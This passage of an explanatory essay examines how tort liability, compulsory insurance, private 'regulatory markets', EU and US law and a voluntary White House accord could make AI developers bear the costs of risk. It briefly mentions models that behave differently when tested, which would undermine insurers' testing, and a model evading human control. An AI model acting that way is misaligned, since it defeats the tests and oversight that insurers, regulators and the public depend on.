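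Liability could also give developers a strong incentive to eliminate the near misses that serve as warning signs without doing much to prevent a catastrophe, as Weil agreed in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The proposed remedy is to base punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so that developers pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A court would then have to estimate this connection as well as the size of the risk.

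Weil also lists harms that liability can't address. If one developer publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and another developer then rushes and causes an accident, no court would hold the first one responsible. A developer may be unable to keep out a hostile government's hackers, even if it would have to pay heavily for a breach. American judgments may be worthless against a foreign company. For such cases Weil accepts some direct rules and government help with security, and suggests subsidies for safety research that rivals can copy.

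### Insurers as supervisors

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover its own losses would not be allowed to deploy the model. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil still combined this requirement with strict liability and punitive damages.

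Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available for victims. The insurer would also lose money if the developer had an accident, and would gain little from an early release. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay $10 billion. An insurer that charged only enough to cover its expected losses would set the premium at $10 million a year. If it could confirm that a safeguard halved the risk, it could lower the premium by $5 million, and the developer would save money if the safeguard cost less than that each year.

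If the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard worked, it would charge $10 million either way. The developer would then have no financial reason to install the safeguard, because the insurer would pay for the accident. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. A law that forced developers to buy insurance from companies unable to judge AI could therefore make the developers' models less safe.

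*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes insurers in other industries that have enforced safety codes, inspected the companies they insure and paid for research. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged companies to adopt safety measures only for show and to hide information. Insurance has the most potential to reduce catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market does least to prevent those. It has much less potential to reduce small accidents and product faults, because companies already risk losing sales over them.

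The article therefore recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and applies to a few major developers. Ideally, these developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer, known as a mutual, so that each had a reason to want the others to be careful. The law would not let a developer use an insurer that it owned alone, since this would only move money between its own accounts. The author works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but might benefit from such a law.

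Today, however, most insurance for AI agents is "silent", according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the same insurance company. Ordinary policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes may cover an agent's errors without mentioning AI, so the insurer hasn't charged for the risk. An insurer that doesn't know it covers AI also has no reason to ask about safeguards. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

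Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the business with the loss, which may make the business more careful. But the exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the business, and victims may have to seek compensation from a company that can't pay.

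Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they usually estimate future losses from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents are changing too fast for this, and suggest testing the agents to help set prices, much as cyber insurers can use simulated attacks. This would give developers and deployers a financial reason to do well in the tests, but it would work badly for any model that behaves differently when tested.

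Insurers also depend on accidents not happening to everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of an AI agent. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and will have fewer than 20 claims in more than 99% of years. But Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments. If the three have equal shares, a fault in one supplier's model could affect about 267 of the businesses at once. The insurer would then face claims of $2.67 billion, nearly 27 times the expected annual total.

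Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which is a larger version of this problem. CBS News reports that the company's prospectus mentions a possible lack of "expertise" as well as capacity. The lack of expertise may matter more for safety. A government could promise to pay for losses above a certain amount, but that wouldn't teach insurers which safeguards work, and it would return part of the risk to taxpayers.

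Trout and colleagues still think that insurance with limits in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with electrical hazards. For larger disasters, they consider a mutual insurer for developers, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

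The comparison with electricity supports the first part of this plan better than the second. Electrical fires were common enough for insurers to learn from them, and a single faulty wire caused limited damage. Faulty refund advice is also common enough for insurers to learn from, but cases of a model evading human control are not, and a single case could cause widespread damage.

### A market for regulators

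Insurers can supervise developers only if they can put a price on the risk. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed another kind of private supervisor that would not need to. They first described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out a fuller version, which has four parts:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents or fraudulent payments.
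2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve that result.
3. Developers and deployers have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which sets requirements, monitors compliance and penalises violations.
4. The private regulators compete for customers, while the government audits them and can withdraw their licences.

A private regulator could, for instance, connect its own software to a bank's AI system and check a sample of transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark doubt governments would build such tools themselves. They expect competition to produce better and cheaper ones, as it does for other services.

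Hadfield and Clark also object to leaving the details to industry. Laws on AI often rely on technical standards written by private bodies, whose committees are mostly engineers employed by the companies concerned. This works well when everyone agrees on the aim, as when a private institute in Philadelphia developed safety standards in 1836 to stop steam boilers exploding on riverboats. But people disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination by an AI system, or how much risk is worth accepting for a useful product. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make these choices and private regulators to work out how to carry them out.

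Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, as they may with auditors. Suppose one regulator charges $5 million and takes two weeks to approve a model, while another charges $20 million and takes two months. A developer that cares only about profit will choose the first unless the second offers it something in return. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many of the highest-rated ones failed. The proposal depends on the government noticing such leniency and withdrawing the regulator's licence.

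How well a government can check a private regulator's results depends on the harm. If the regulator oversees lending systems, officials can count how many fraudulent payments those systems approve and compare the figure with the target. If it oversees the prevention of catastrophes, officials will have no failures to count until the first catastrophe happens. A lenient regulator and a strict one would look the same for years, so the government would have to judge their methods itself, which is the task it was trying to delegate.

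There may also be too few customers and suppliers for real competition. The model in *Both eyes open* (2023) assumes that the government can make every AI company use a regulator before deployment. It leaves open whether the regulators would be new companies founded by developers' former staff or existing institutions that divide the market among themselves. Former staff would understand the AI models, but they might hesitate to penalise old colleagues or a possible future employer.

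The original version of SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct.

The legal protection in SB 813 would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but it conflicts with Weil's approach. It would have reduced a certified developer's risk of liability for dangers the certifier missed, where strict liability is most useful. Hadfield and Clark's version doesn't need this protection because it requires developers to use a private regulator.

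### What the law requires so far

European law goes furthest towards making AI companies pay for harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm caused by defects even if they were careful, which EU lawmakers justify as a fair way to divide the risks of modern technology. A court can presume a defect or its effect if the case is so complex that the victim would have great difficulty proving it.

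The directive also covers makers of defective components, so a victim may be able to claim from the developer of a model as well as from the company that built it into a product. That would weaken Tsoy's assumption that only the deployer bears the cost of accidents. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. Someone in Moffatt's position, or a business that lost money because of a model's mistake, would still have to rely on other law.

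A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue companies under national law for careless use of AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's carelessness caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose harm the product directive does not cover therefore still depend on national rules of proof, which vary.

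The EU's AI Act sets rules in advance. EU lawmakers present it as a way to both encourage the use of trustworthy AI and protect health, safety and basic rights. Developers of the most capable general models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The *National Law Review* reported in July that an amending law had postponed the act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

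American states have mostly required transparency from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul justified it partly by saying that the federal government had failed to protect the public.

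These penalties are tiny for the largest companies. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. The duty to report may have more effect than the fine for ignoring it, because a report gives customers, insurers and courts information they would otherwise lack.

The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented the accord as a way for companies to "self-police" and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. According to NDTV Profit, he called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In October he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a new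 "Super Intelligence Force".

An accord of this kind can help companies that already want to be careful by assuring them that their rivals have made the same promise. It does little to change the incentives of companies that don't want to be careful. A signatory that dismissed its auditor to release a model sooner would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not fines or damages.

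### A fine compared with a month's delay

The AI Act's fines are larger, but a rough calculation suggests they could still be smaller than the benefit of releasing a model early. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $138 million. Its revenue is now about $5.65 billion a month. If a new model would increase that by 10%, delaying the release by a month would cost about $565 million in sales, or four times the maximum fine.

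The comparison changes quickly because the fine depends on the previous year's turnover. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches its third-quarter revenue, its total for the year will be about $50 billion, and a fine imposed in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion.

| Year on which the fine is based | Maximum fine | Sales increase at which a month's delay costs as much |
|---|---|---|
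| 2025 | $138 million | 2.4% |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 27% |

A company also has to consider how likely a fine is. If the model would increase sales by 10%, the larger fine would outweigh a month's delay only if the chance of receiving it were above about 38%. The Commission has never had to prove a case of this kind, and it may impose less than the maximum. On these figures, a company that cared only about money might well release the model and accept the risk.

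The calculation probably overstates the cost of waiting. A fine comes straight out of profit, but a company that delays a model also avoids the cost of running it. If running the model used up half of the extra revenue, the delay would cost about $283 million. That is still twice the fine based on 2025, but a 19% chance of the larger fine would be enough to outweigh it.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from there, losing it for three months would cost about $3.4 billion. A regulator that can stop sales may therefore deter a fast-growing developer more than one that can only fine it a percentage of last year's revenue. California's withdrawal of Cruise's permit may likewise have been a stronger deterrent than the fines that followed.

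### The case against more rules

Regulation can protect large companies, as critics of Amodei's proposals say, because large companies can more easily afford to comply. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.02% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. California and New York avoid much of this problem by imposing their main requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This exempts small companies with dangerous models, but small companies can rarely afford to train one.

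Large companies can also influence the rules. Hadfield and Clark note that small businesses and public interest groups can rarely afford full-time staff to take part in setting standards. They report that industry groups supplied 60 to 65% of the responses to one American accounting standard-setter's discussion papers. Developers that help write a safety standard may choose tests their own models already pass. This is a reason to pay independent experts to take part, but also to expect some rules to be worse than their supporters hope.

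Another objection is that laws can make a poor measure permanent. The AI Act presumes that a general model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This is easy to check, but developers need less computing for a given ability as methods improve, so a later model could be more dangerous while staying below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it as systemic risks, but this helps only if officials keep up with the technology.

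Liability adapts more easily because a court can consider the harm a model actually did. But it doesn't avoid this problem entirely, since developers may concentrate on precautions that look good in court. Weil expects that if developers expected to pay for harm, they would do what any rule that clearly passes a cost-benefit test requires, even without the rule. That argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents, but much less so where victims can't sue or developers can't pay.

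Rules can also do harm by delaying useful products. If a medical model would save 1,200 lives a year, 300 people it could have saved would die during a three-month review. The review would be worthwhile only if it prevented greater harm. Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power. Weil says that American rules almost entirely stifled its development after 1974, although it has proved much safer than coal or gas. While regulators prevented nuclear accidents, people kept breathing smoke from plants that nuclear power might have replaced.

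Fear of errors and malfunctions, like regulation, can slow adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for this reason. Clear liability and reliable insurance might persuade some of them to use it sooner. Trout and colleagues also point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, construction projects froze and airlines stopped flying. If a government waited for an AI disaster before deciding who would pay, businesses might suddenly be unable to insure even harmless uses of the technology.

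Weil doesn't think the nuclear rules are a good model for AI. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear operators' liability and required them to buy insurance up to that limit, while safety rules governed the plants. Engineers knew how to make a reactor safe, so regulators could write rules that worked. Nobody knows how to make AI systems of unlimited ability safe, and a limit on liability would weaken developers' incentive to find out.

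The objection about delay is strongest against rules that cover every use of AI. A review that applied only to models with new and dangerous abilities would leave hospitals and businesses free to use the models already on sale. They would wait a few months longer for the improved ones.
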